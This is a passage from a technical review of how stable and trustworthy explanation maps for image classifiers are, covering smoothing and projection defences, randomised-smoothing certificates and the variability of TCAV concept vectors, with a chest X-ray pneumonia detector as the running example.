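Their experiments suggest that the explanation also applies to deeper networks. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, training with larger permitted changes gave smaller gradient sums and sparser maps. When they limited the total length of the change instead of the change per pixel, the maps did not become sparser on an additional measure, Hoyer sparsity. This suggests that the sparsity results largely from how the developer defines a small change. A sparse map could just as well consist of the token.

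The same penalty helps explain how a sparse map can remain unstable. In the two-pixel case, the models $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ are equally sensitive by this measure. Changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes either output by at most $\varepsilon$, and the absolute gradients add up to 1 in both. The average always has the map $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the maximum has a sparser map that flips between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If both models fit the data equally well, the gradient penalty does not favour the one with the stable map.

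### What the accuracy loss means in a hospital

The loss of accuracy from robust training varies widely between these studies. With a permitted change of 10% of the brightness range, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette it fell by 25.5 points, while accuracy under attack rose by only about 11. Each step of the ImageNette training search was about twice as large as the whole permitted change, so better settings might reduce the loss. EGAT lost little or no accuracy with a permitted change of 2%, and Lunk and colleagues found that small permitted changes already made maps sparser at nearly the usual accuracy. A developer can therefore start with a small limit and raise it only if the maps still fail the worst-case test.

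An average accuracy figure can hide which patients the more stable network diagnoses less accurately. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on anything that a change within the limit could erase. A faint opacity may differ from the surrounding lung by only a few per cent in brightness, while the metal token stands out far more. Adversarial training could therefore make the network rely less on signs of early pneumonia and more on the token. None of these studies tested this on X-rays, but a developer can check by comparing the two networks on only the subtle cases and then removing the token.

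### When the supplier is not trusted

A model can predict correctly while its explanation maps mislead, because ordinary training does not determine the gradient components that point away from the data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing these components as a defence.

Real X-rays are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. They can be pictured as a thin, curved sheet in a space with one dimension per pixel. Training and testing check the network's output only on the sheet, so they fix its slope along the sheet but not at right angles to it. Since there are far more directions away from the sheet than along it, the unfixed part can dominate a gradient map. The defence keeps only the part along the sheet:

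$$\hat\phi(x) = P\,\phi(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^\top,$$

where $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the sheet near $x$.

Suppose two pixels are identical in every image. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then always agree, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The data vary only along $q = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and projecting either gradient onto that direction gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Two models that agree on all realistic images get the same projected map.

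In practice, the assessor has to estimate the sheet. For simple datasets, Anders and colleagues found an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface through them. CIFAR-10 images had too few close neighbours for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and took the directions along the sheet from its reconstruction step. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they say that doing the same for ImageNet would be difficult and require a lot of computation. An assessor should use films that the supplier did not choose, because the choice of data determines which directions remain.

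The projected maps of the original and manipulated models looked very similar. They were also less noisy, as expected if much of the noise comes from directions that training never constrained.

But projection removes information that may matter. In the example, one model uses only the first pixel, yet the projected map gives that pixel only half the credit. A token and inverted colours that always occur together would also share the credit, whichever one the network uses. The difference becomes important if the hospital changes its scanner settings but keeps the token. As with AXE, only an intervention on one of the two can show which one the network uses.

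Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, suggest a much cheaper change to Grad-CAM. A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities with a formula, softmax, that depends only on the differences between scores. If the scores are 6, 2 and 1, adding 3 to each leaves every probability unchanged. Grad-CAM, however, looks at the gradient of one score, so its map can reflect something that all the scores share and that has no effect on the decision. DiffGradCAM subtracts the mean of the other scores before it computes the weights:

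$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} y^j, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \Delta^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Here, $y^c$ is the score of the class being explained and $C$ is the number of classes. In the example, $\Delta^c$ is 4.5 both before and after the addition.

Piland and colleagues tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four CNNs. On unmanipulated networks, its maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's. They then compared each network's maps with those of a manipulated copy. The table gives the mean squared difference between maps scaled from 0 to 1, so lower is better. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant that weights each position in the grid separately.

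| Network | Grad-CAM | DiffGradCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.148 |

DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks, but no less on ConvNeXt, the most recent design. Grad-CAM++ did about as well on the first three without using score differences, so they can't be the only way to get the benefit. DiffGradCAM also doesn't help a pneumonia detector with a single output, because that output already represents the difference between "pneumonia" and "healthy".

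A buyer cannot tell from a network's accuracy whether its explanations are misleading. In a separate experiment on detecting fake irises, networks trained to give misleading maps scored 0.977, and those trained with human guidance scored 0.972.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Researchers publish these defences, and a supplier may well know which explainer a hospital uses, so the tester needs to repeat the worst-case search on the defended map. Reusing an attack on the plain gradient after switching to a smoothed one shows only that the old attack no longer works. For an average of explainers, the search should target the whole average. For SmoothGrad, it should draw new noise at each step, unless the deployed explainer always uses the same noise, in which case it should use that noise. For a retrained network, the search has to start again with the new weights. If the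 search changes the map less than random noise of the same size does, it has probably failed, and the tester can't conclude that the map is stable.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran this kind of test and found both forms of smoothing substantially harder to manipulate than the plain explainers, though not immune. Anders and colleagues did the equivalent for manipulated models by training networks specifically to mislead the projected maps, which were still considerably more resistant than ordinary ones. The evidence for DiffGradCAM is weaker, because the manipulated networks were built to mislead ordinary class activation maps. Piland and colleagues' claim that it is "not susceptible" to this kind of manipulation is stronger than such a test can support. For a model from an untrusted supplier, removing the suspected feature and watching the output is a useful second check because it doesn't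 rely on gradients.

### A stable map of the wrong thing

Even a map that no search can move may show a network relying on the wrong evidence. Chen and colleagues make this point about earlier training methods, and one of their own results shows why. Take two images with the same object and different backgrounds, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the backgrounds. If the gradient map satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant $\kappa$, then

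$$|f(x_{test}) - f(x_{train})| \le \|\nabla_{bg} f(x_{train})\|\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\nabla_{bg} f$ is the part of the gradient that falls on the background. A perfectly stable map has $\kappa = 0$, which removes only the second term. The first remains as large as the network's reliance on the background makes it.

An extreme case is a network that scores pneumonia as $0.1a + 0.9b$, where $a$ is the opacity and $b$ is the token. Its gradient is $(0.1, 0.9)$ for every film, so the map is perfectly stable and correct, but the network is useless at a hospital without tokens. A developer could use the map to see that the network relies mainly on the token, but an assessor who took the map's stability as evidence that the network was sound would be misled.

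Smoothing, averaging and projection can also produce a stable map that misdescribes the network. After adding any of them, the developer should repeat the test with a planted marker from the earlier checks. If removing the marker changes the diagnosis but the new map no longer shows the marker, the defence has hidden the kind of shortcut the explainer was supposed to find.

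## Proving that an explanation will not change

An explanation map that no known attack can change may still change under a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to protect networks' predictions. A certificate is a proof that the output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original, so it also covers attacks within that distance that nobody has invented yet.

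Such proofs are hard to get by analysing the network itself. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that methods for determining exactly whether a harmful change exists had scaled only to networks with about 100,000 activations. Bounds from a network's Lipschitz constant could handle larger networks but tended to be very loose. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it needs only the network's outputs.

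### Randomised smoothing

Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, many times over, and let the network classify each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that gets the most votes:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\epsilon) = c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A small change $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much. If the winning class has a share $p_A$ of the votes, its share after the change is at least

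$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The class keeps its majority as long as this share stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

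With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $p_A = 0.75$, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$. A change of half that length can lower the share from 75% to 63%, and a change of the full length can lower it to 50%. The worst case is a network that separates the two classes with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Because such a network is possible, the vote alone is not enough to prove a larger radius.

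The proof assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a CNN or a transformer of any size. But nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network. The tester instead counts votes on a sample of noisy copies, calculates a lower confidence limit for $p_A$, and abstains if the limit is not above one half. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. One of their ImageNet networks had an accuracy of 67%, and 49% of the test images had both a correct prediction and a certificate covering perturbations up to length 0.5.

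### One number for a whole map

A network's gradient map can change even when its prediction doesn't. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) searched for input changes that disturb the gradient map of a network trained to resist attacks on its predictions. On average, 58.5% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter of the map stayed in that quarter, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network.

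They therefore applied smoothing to the map itself. Their certificate is a lower limit on the top-$K$ overlap, the measure from the worst-case test. Suppose an explainer gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest score after averaging over the noisy copies. If

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]},$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ for every change of length up to $\rho$. To guarantee 8 of the top 10, for example, the eighth-largest score has to be far enough above the twelfth-largest. The factor of 2 is necessary because one score can fall while the other rises.

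The certificate was useless for SmoothGrad with scores scaled from 0 to 1. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the sampling error in a score could reach 0.395, so the certificate required two scores to differ by at least 0.79. Using 8,192 copies cut the error to 0.031, but the guarantees were still poor. They became useful only when Levine and colleagues set the top-ranked pixels of each noisy copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

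Later work tightened these bounds or changed the measure of similarity. In *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, for instance, Wang and Kong (2024) turned the certification of smoothed maps into a simple optimisation problem. All these certificates give one number per image, which does not show where the map can change. If a certificate guarantees that 80% of the top 10,035 pixels (a fifth of a 224 by 224 map) will stay in place, the other 2,007 can still change. A metal token of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 400, so it could vanish from the map without violating the guarantee.

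### Certifying each pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels one by one. They treat the map as a segmentation, an image in which every pixel has a label, such as "road" or "car" in a street scene. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, had already shown how to certify such labels. For an attribution map, the labels are simply "important" and "unimportant". The method works with any explainer because it needs only the finished maps:

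1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.15$.
2. Compute the map for each copy.
3. In each map, mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels with 1 and the rest with 0.
4. For each pixel, count how many copies agree on the mark.
5. Certify the mark if a statistical test shows that the true rate of agreement is above a threshold $\tau = 0.75$. Otherwise abstain, and colour the pixel grey.

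Agreement among 75 of the 100 copies is not enough, because a pixel whose true rate is below the threshold can reach 75 by luck. With 50,176 pixels to test, even a small chance of this per pixel would produce false certificates somewhere in the map. Fischer and colleagues' algorithm keeps the chance of even one false certificate below 0.1% for the whole map. A pixel tested alone would need 89 copies to agree, but dividing the 0.1% equally among all the pixels raises this to at least 96. Holm's correction, which is less strict, lowers it to 95 once more than four fifths of the pixels have passed.

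The same arithmetic explains why no explainer had any certified pixels when Anani and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95. A pixel with a true rate of 95% gets the same mark in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time. Even a unanimous vote therefore can't meet the 0.1% limit, so higher thresholds need more copies.

Suppose the explainer for the two-pixel model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is the gradient, and the higher-scoring pixel is marked. At $(1.00, 0.80)$, the first pixel is larger in 83% of noisy copies. This exceeds 75%, so a tester with enough copies can certify that the mark will survive any input change of length up to 0.10. One hundred copies would usually be too few, but 1,000 would be enough. The nearest tie is 0.14 away, so the certificate is correct but conservative. At $(1.00, 0.99)$, where a tiny step reversed the gradient map, the first pixel is larger in only 52% of copies, and the method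 abstains.

### How small the certified changes are

A length of 0.10 is hard to picture because the change can be spread over many pixels or concentrated in a few. Anani and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values, but earlier work on smoothing uses 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly, the permitted change to each is

$$\frac{0.101}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00026,$$

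or about 0.07 of one grey level on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows how much larger the change can be when it affects fewer values.

| Number of values changed by the same amount | Largest certified change, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8 |
| 100 | 2.6 |
| 1,200 (a colour patch of 20 by 20 pixels) | 0.7 |
| 150,528 (the whole image) | 0.07 |

If the noise was instead added after the usual rescaling of ImageNet images, which divides each value by about 0.22, all these figures shrink to less than a quarter of the values given.

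Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so an altered file within this radius can differ from the original in at most 665 of its 150,528 values, by one level each. Brightening the whole image by one level is a change 15 times the radius. The searches that moved a map from a truck to a cloud could change every value by up to 8 levels, which is a change of up to about 120 times the radius. Certifying against changes that large with a threshold of 0.75 would require noise with a standard deviation 18 times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the image.

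A certificate therefore can't replace the worst-case test. It rules out harm from every tiny change, including those no search would find, while the worst-case test searches for harmful examples among much larger changes. A wide range of changes between these sizes may be harmful even if both tests go well. Anani and colleagues also tried radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require noise of about 0.25 and 0.33, and most explainers had fewer certified pixels at the larger radii.

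### Which explainers had stable pixels

The experiments covered 12 explainers and five ImageNet networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Anani and colleagues drew 100 images at random from those that two of the networks classified with high confidence, and used 100 noisy samples for each image. They computed every map for both the input pixels and the network's last spatial layer, and enlarged that layer's coarse grid to the size of the image. They did not run LRP or CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on the transformer.

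They scored the results in three ways:

- **Percentage certified** is the share of pixels with a certified mark, whether important or unimportant.
- **Certified GridPG** adapts the grid pointing game. Of the pixels certified as important, it gives the share that lie in the correct cell.
- **Deletion** removes the pixels certified as important, starting with those that qualify at the smallest $K$, and records how fast the network's confidence falls.

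RISE and LRP gave the best balance of the three. At the input, RISE had the highest percentage of certified pixels, followed by LRP, while the other gradient and propagation methods had almost none. RISE also did well on the transformer, where the Grad-CAM family did badly.

RISE probably benefits from averaging, since each map combines 6,000 random masks. It draws the masks on a 6 by 6 grid and then enlarges them, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores. Occlusion, which slides one mask across the image in a fixed order, had far fewer certified pixels at the input. LRP's settings may explain its result. In most convolutional layers, Anani and colleagues used a rule that passes relevance back only through positive contributions. This prevents the near-cancellation of positive and negative terms that can make the fraction in basic LRP very large. Their three measures don't include the weight-scrambling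 test, so a developer who wants to use these settings should run it first.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the opposite problem at the last layer. On the CNNs, nearly all their pixels had certificates, but they located the correct cell no better than chance. Their maps showed almost the same grid-like pattern whatever the image contained, so noise barely changed them. Anani and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. In the ResNets, another likely cause is that the network averages the last grid over all positions before classifying the image, which makes the gradient the same at every position. These maps would have ranked among the best on the percentage certified alone.

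The other two measures also have weaknesses. At the input, the plain gradient scored higher on Certified GridPG than LRP, although almost none of the gradient's pixels were certified. The measure ignores grey pixels, so ten certified pixels in the right place count as much as ten thousand. Lowering $K$ also raises the score, partly because one cell of a two-by-two grid holds only 25% of the pixels. If a map's top 50% are all certified, at most half of them can fit into the correct cell, whereas the top 10% can all fit.

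The deletion test removes only certified pixels, so an explainer with few of them can't cause a steep fall in confidence. LRP and RISE caused the steepest falls at the input, but this may be partly due to the number of pixels removed. At the last layer, even the uninformative gradient maps caused steep falls, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the damage a grid of blank pixels does to an image.

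### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate applies to the map produced by voting over noisy maps. The ordinary heatmap, computed once on the clean image, has no guarantee and can still change. Displaying it next to a certificate would mislead the radiologist, so the supplier should display the certified map instead.

That map describes how the network behaves under heavy noise. A standard deviation of 0.15 is about 38 grey levels, and at that level a faint opacity that differs from healthy lung by a few per cent may no longer affect the network's output. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images because a network trained without such noise may misclassify images that contain it. A hospital with a finished network can't do this, but it can check how often the network gives the noisy copies the same diagnosis as the original film.

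The theorem is also weaker than its wording suggests. The proof shows only that a certified label keeps its majority throughout the radius, although both Fischer and colleagues and Anani and colleagues state that the label stays the same. At the edge of the radius, agreement can fall from 75% to just over 50%, and a tester who reran the procedure there would have to abstain. Someone who alters a film within the radius could therefore turn parts of the certified map grey. They could not easily add a false mark, because if a pixel has a certificate on the altered film, the original film lies within the radius and has the same majority mark.

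Rotations, shifts and contrast changes usually far exceed the radius. Fischer and colleagues show how to adapt the method to rotations for segmentation, but Anani and colleagues certify only changes measured by length. The method also takes the network as given, so a supplier who trains a network to produce misleading maps can get certificates for them.

A certificate that an explanation map will not change does not show that the map reflects what the network used. An explainer that drew the same two lungs for every chest X-ray would be certified for every pixel at any perturbation radius, because its map never depends on the input.

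A certificate for the map doesn't cover the prediction. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues for a single certificate that covers both. For smoothed maps this can take little extra computation, because the tester can also record the network's diagnosis on each noisy copy. If all 100 copies get the same diagnosis, the smoothed diagnosis has a certified radius of about 0.22, more than twice the map's.

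### Bounds for masking methods

For explainers that hide parts of the image, a guarantee is possible without smoothing. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le g\,h\,\|x - x'\|_2.$$

The factor $g$ depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. If the filler is a fixed value or is taken at random from other images, $g$ is the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. If the filler must fit the visible pixels, $g$ rises to $L + 2BM$, where $B$ bounds the size of the output and $M$ bounds how fast the choice of filler changes with the visible pixels. A realistic filler can therefore make the map less stable, although it avoids the unrealistic images that cause problems in deletion tests. The factor $h$ depends on how the explainer turns the masked scores into a map.

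An occlusion map has such a bound because each score is the difference between two outputs. Each output changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, so each score changes by at most twice that, and a map of $d$ patches changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|$ in total. In the two-pixel model, $L = 1$ and the step from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.995, 1.00)$ has length 0.011, so the occlusion map can move by at most 0.032. It moves by 0.011, while the gradient map, which has no such bound, moves by 1.41.

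This bound limits the scores but not their order, so the top-ranked pixel can still change, as it does for occlusion in this example. The bound is also of little practical use without a good value of $L$, and *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* calls the exact constant intractable for large networks. That paper, from August 2026, still says that explanation certification "barely exists". It proposes exact formulas for simple models such as decision trees, smoothing for deep networks, and computed Lipschitz constants for small networks trained to imitate large ones.

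Lin and colleagues' second theorem, for altered models, limits the difference between two models' maps by the distance between the models' outputs, measured in a way that depends on how the explainer removes features. Masking methods also query the models on masked films, so an assessor who compares two models only on ordinary films can't rely on the theorem.

### Guarantees about the prediction

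Some recent methods certify that the highlighted features are enough for the prediction, which is closer to faithfulness than to stability. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) starts with only the highlighted features of an image visible. It calls the selection stable if revealing more features doesn't change its explanatory power, and proves relaxed versions of this property for a smoothed classifier. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that such methods need heavy smoothing and often give overly cautious guarantees. Their method gives a probability of stability instead of an absolute guarantee and works with any attribution method.

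Logic-based explanations give a stricter guarantee. The procedure in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) starts with all the features fixed at their actual values and frees them one at a time. After each step, a solver checks whether any values of the freed features could change the predicted class. If so, the procedure fixes the feature it just freed again. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation. They guarantee the class, and none of them is superfluous. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's confidence, which could still fall from 95% to 55%, so the study also develops a version that covers confidence.

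The result can depend on the order in which the solver frees the features. In the toy X-ray model, either the opacity or the metal token is enough for a diagnosis of pneumonia. Freeing the token first leaves the opacity as the explanation, and freeing the opacity first leaves the token. Both explanations are provably correct, but a developer who saw only the one with the opacity would not learn that the token alone can trigger the diagnosis.

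## Explaining a trained network through human concepts

Even a certified heatmap shows only where the evidence lies in an image. A bright patch over the lower lung could indicate fluid, a tube or the contrast of a particular scanner. In 2018, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets a tester check how a named property affects a prediction, such as whether fluid in the lung makes a network more likely to predict pneumonia. TCAV works on a trained network, so a hospital can use it on a model it bought if the supplier gives access to the internal activations.

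### TCAV step by step

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe the procedure. The tester

1. collects images that show the concept, and comparison images (the negatives), usually drawn at random from the training data;
2. chooses a layer, which splits the network into a lower part $h$ that turns an image into a list of activations and an upper part $g$ that turns the activations into class scores;
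3. trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets, and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, as the concept activation vector (CAV) $v$;
4. takes images of one class $k$ and computes for each how fast the class score rises as the activations move along $v$;
5. counts the share of images for which it rises;
6. repeats all this with fresh negatives, averages the scores and runs a significance test.

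In symbols, the sensitivity of an image $x$ and the TCAV score of a set of $m$ images are

$$S(x) = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{x : S(x) > 0\}.$$

A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. A score near 0 normally means that the concept counts against the class, but saturation can also cause it, because the sensitivity is a gradient. In the toy X-ray model from the first section, every gradient is zero for films with both an opacity and a token, so no sensitivity is positive and the opacity gets a TCAV score of 0. A reader would conclude that opacities count against pneumonia. The tester should look at the sensitivities before interpreting a low score.

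High scores also need to be compared with a baseline. If the gradient is nearly the same for all pneumonia films, almost any vector scores close to 0 or 1, including one fitted to two random sets of images. Such random vectors score 0.5 only on average. Testers therefore fit a batch of them and use a t-test to check whether the concept's scores differ from the random vectors' scores.

The result of this test depends on the number of runs. Suppose the concept's scores average 0.55 and the random ones 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. With 10 runs per group, $t$ is about 1.1, which is not significant, but with 100 runs per group it rises to about 3.5, which is significant. The concept's effect is equally small in both cases, so the report should always give the size of the difference.

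### How two laboratories can get opposite answers

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first responds to haze in the lung, and the second to the look of a film taken at a patient's bedside. Films with fluid in the lung have average activations of $(2, 1)$, and the gradient of the pneumonia score is $(-1, 3)$. Two laboratories use the same network and the same fluid films, but different negatives. Both compute the concept vector as the mean activations of the fluid films minus those of the negatives.

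| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives | Clear films taken at the bedside | Equally hazy films taken standing up |
| Mean activations of negatives | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Concept vector | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Sensitivity | −2 | +6 |

Laboratory A reports that fluid counts against pneumonia, while laboratory B reports that it counts strongly in favour. If all the pneumonia films have nearly the same gradient, the TCAV score is 0 for laboratory A and 1 for laboratory B. Both results will probably pass the significance test, because each laboratory redraws its negative examples from its own source. Collecting more images would make both laboratories more confident without resolving the disagreement.

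Neither laboratory has miscalculated. B's negatives match the fluid films in haze, so the vector labelled "fluid" actually represents the difference between bedside and standing films. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) makes this dependence on the negatives explicit by describing a relative vector from one concept to another.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, put the same point in terms of probability. They treat the vector as random, because it depends on which images the tester happens to draw. For the difference of means, with $n_c$ concept images and $n_r$ negatives, they show that

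$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_c - \mu_r, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c} + \frac{\Sigma_r}{n_r},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations in each group. Sample size appears only in the second formula. More images reduce the scatter around $\mu_c - \mu_r$, but the two laboratories have different values of $\mu_r$, so their disagreement stays.

The covariance formula also implies that adding easily collected negatives cannot remove all the variation in a concept vector. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples. If an activation has a variance of 4 among the concept images, using 50 of them leaves a standard deviation of 0.28 in the corresponding entry of the vector, even with unlimited negatives. Two laboratories using different sets of 50 fluid films would therefore still get somewhat different vectors.

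Schnoor and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this freedom. They manipulated vectors for a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs so that the sensitivities of several classes shifted in directions chosen in advance. They altered the activations directly, as a worst case, which doesn't prove that ordinary images could be found with the same effect. But the two laboratories got opposite signs without any bad intent. A supplier who picks the negatives can try several sets and publish the most flattering result, which is a good reason for the assessor to pick the negatives instead.

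### What changes from run to run

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of negatives $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors at each size and repeated this ten times. The variance of the vector fell roughly as $1/N$ for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, so doubling the negatives roughly halves it. They also proved this scaling for several ways of fitting the vector, with the concept images held fixed.

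The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, stayed about the same in most settings as $N$ grew, and a tester could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau trace this to borderline images, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. No matter how precise the vector becomes, a tiny change in it can still flip the sign of that sensitivity and turn an image's vote from 0 to 1. They suggest splitting the negatives among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. A tester who needs a stable vector, for instance to remove a bias from a network, is better off putting all the negatives into one run.

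Repeated runs used to take a lot of computation because each one trained a classifier on very long lists of activations. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) replaced the classifier with simple averages in *FastCAV*. Their vector points from the mean of all the activations to the mean of the concept activations. When the concept and negative sets are the same size, this is the same direction as the difference between their means. They compared the method with the usual linear support vector machine (SVM) on 60 concept images and 60 negatives, and redrew the negatives 30 times. The similarity columns give the average cosine between the resulting vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

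| Network | Seconds per vector, FastCAV | Seconds per vector, SVM | Similarity, FastCAV | Similarity, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.1 | 135.4 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 5.5 | 269.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1 | 50.5 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 6.1 | 301.6 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV speeds up computation over the SVM by 46.4 times on average and 63.6 times at most. The ResNet50 row implies a speed-up of about 123 times, so the reported figures were probably averaged differently. The gain is large either way. Testing 50 concepts at four layers against 100 sets of negatives requires 20,000 vectors, which would take 31 days with the SVM and about six hours with FastCAV at the ResNet50 speeds.

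The similarity figures overstate FastCAV's consistency, because all 30 vectors share the same concept images and so have a common part even if the concept is meaningless. If a tester labelled 60 random images "concept" and compared them with other random images, the shared and changing parts would be about equally large, and the cosine similarity would be near 0.5. Against that baseline, 0.82 is good, but the 0.60 that FastCAV scored on one of the vision transformers is weak. The SVM's values below 0.5 are partly due to its training algorithm, which gives a different answer each time.

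In a test closer to the pneumonia detector, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a CNN on chest X-rays and used software to extract the concepts from the radiologists' reports. FastCAV took 0.006 seconds per vector and the SVM 0.439, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.46. But both methods' vectors separated X-rays showing a concept from the others with only about 72% accuracy. Either the network encodes many of these findings weakly, or the labels from the reports are unreliable. A tester should check this accuracy first, because a vector that doesn't separate the two groups can't be used to measure how the network uses the concept.

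The two kinds of vector were usually close, with average cosines between 0.81 and 0.90, but even a moderate angle can reverse a conclusion. The Fisher discriminant, a linear classifier, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that it gives the same direction as FastCAV when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose laboratory A's two activations each have a variance of 1 but a correlation of −0.5. The vector then changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(2.67, 1.33)$, and the sensitivity from $-2$ to $+1.33$. A classifier is trained to separate two groups as well as possible, so it will use a correlated activation if that helps. The difference of means describes how the activations differ when the concept is present, which is closer to what TCAV is meant to measure.

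The choice of layer matters just as much. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked ResNet50 as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and ranked textures by how early and how well each layer separated them from random images. "Wave" ranked first in the first of the network's four blocks, second in the next and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. A tester who looked only at the last block would conclude that the network had hardly learned "wave". According to Wenkmann and Garreau's summary, Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept point in inconsistent directions at different layers. They also found that vectors mix related concepts and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

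### A smoother score

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, address the borderline images by replacing each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In the version for a whole class, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function from the section on certificates and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of $S(x_i)$ that comes from sampling the example images. A sensitivity far above zero still counts as almost 1, but one close to zero counts as about a half. Images with a gradient of exactly zero also count as a half, which removes the misleading score of 0 in the saturated toy model.

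The setting $\kappa$ controls how sharp the votes are, and very large values give ordinary TCAV. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if the errors are normally distributed and the tester has no prior expectation. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same mean as an average over $s$ separate runs but needs only one vector. For one image and a concept with no effect, the formulas give the following spreads.

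| Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one vector | 0.5 | 0.50 |
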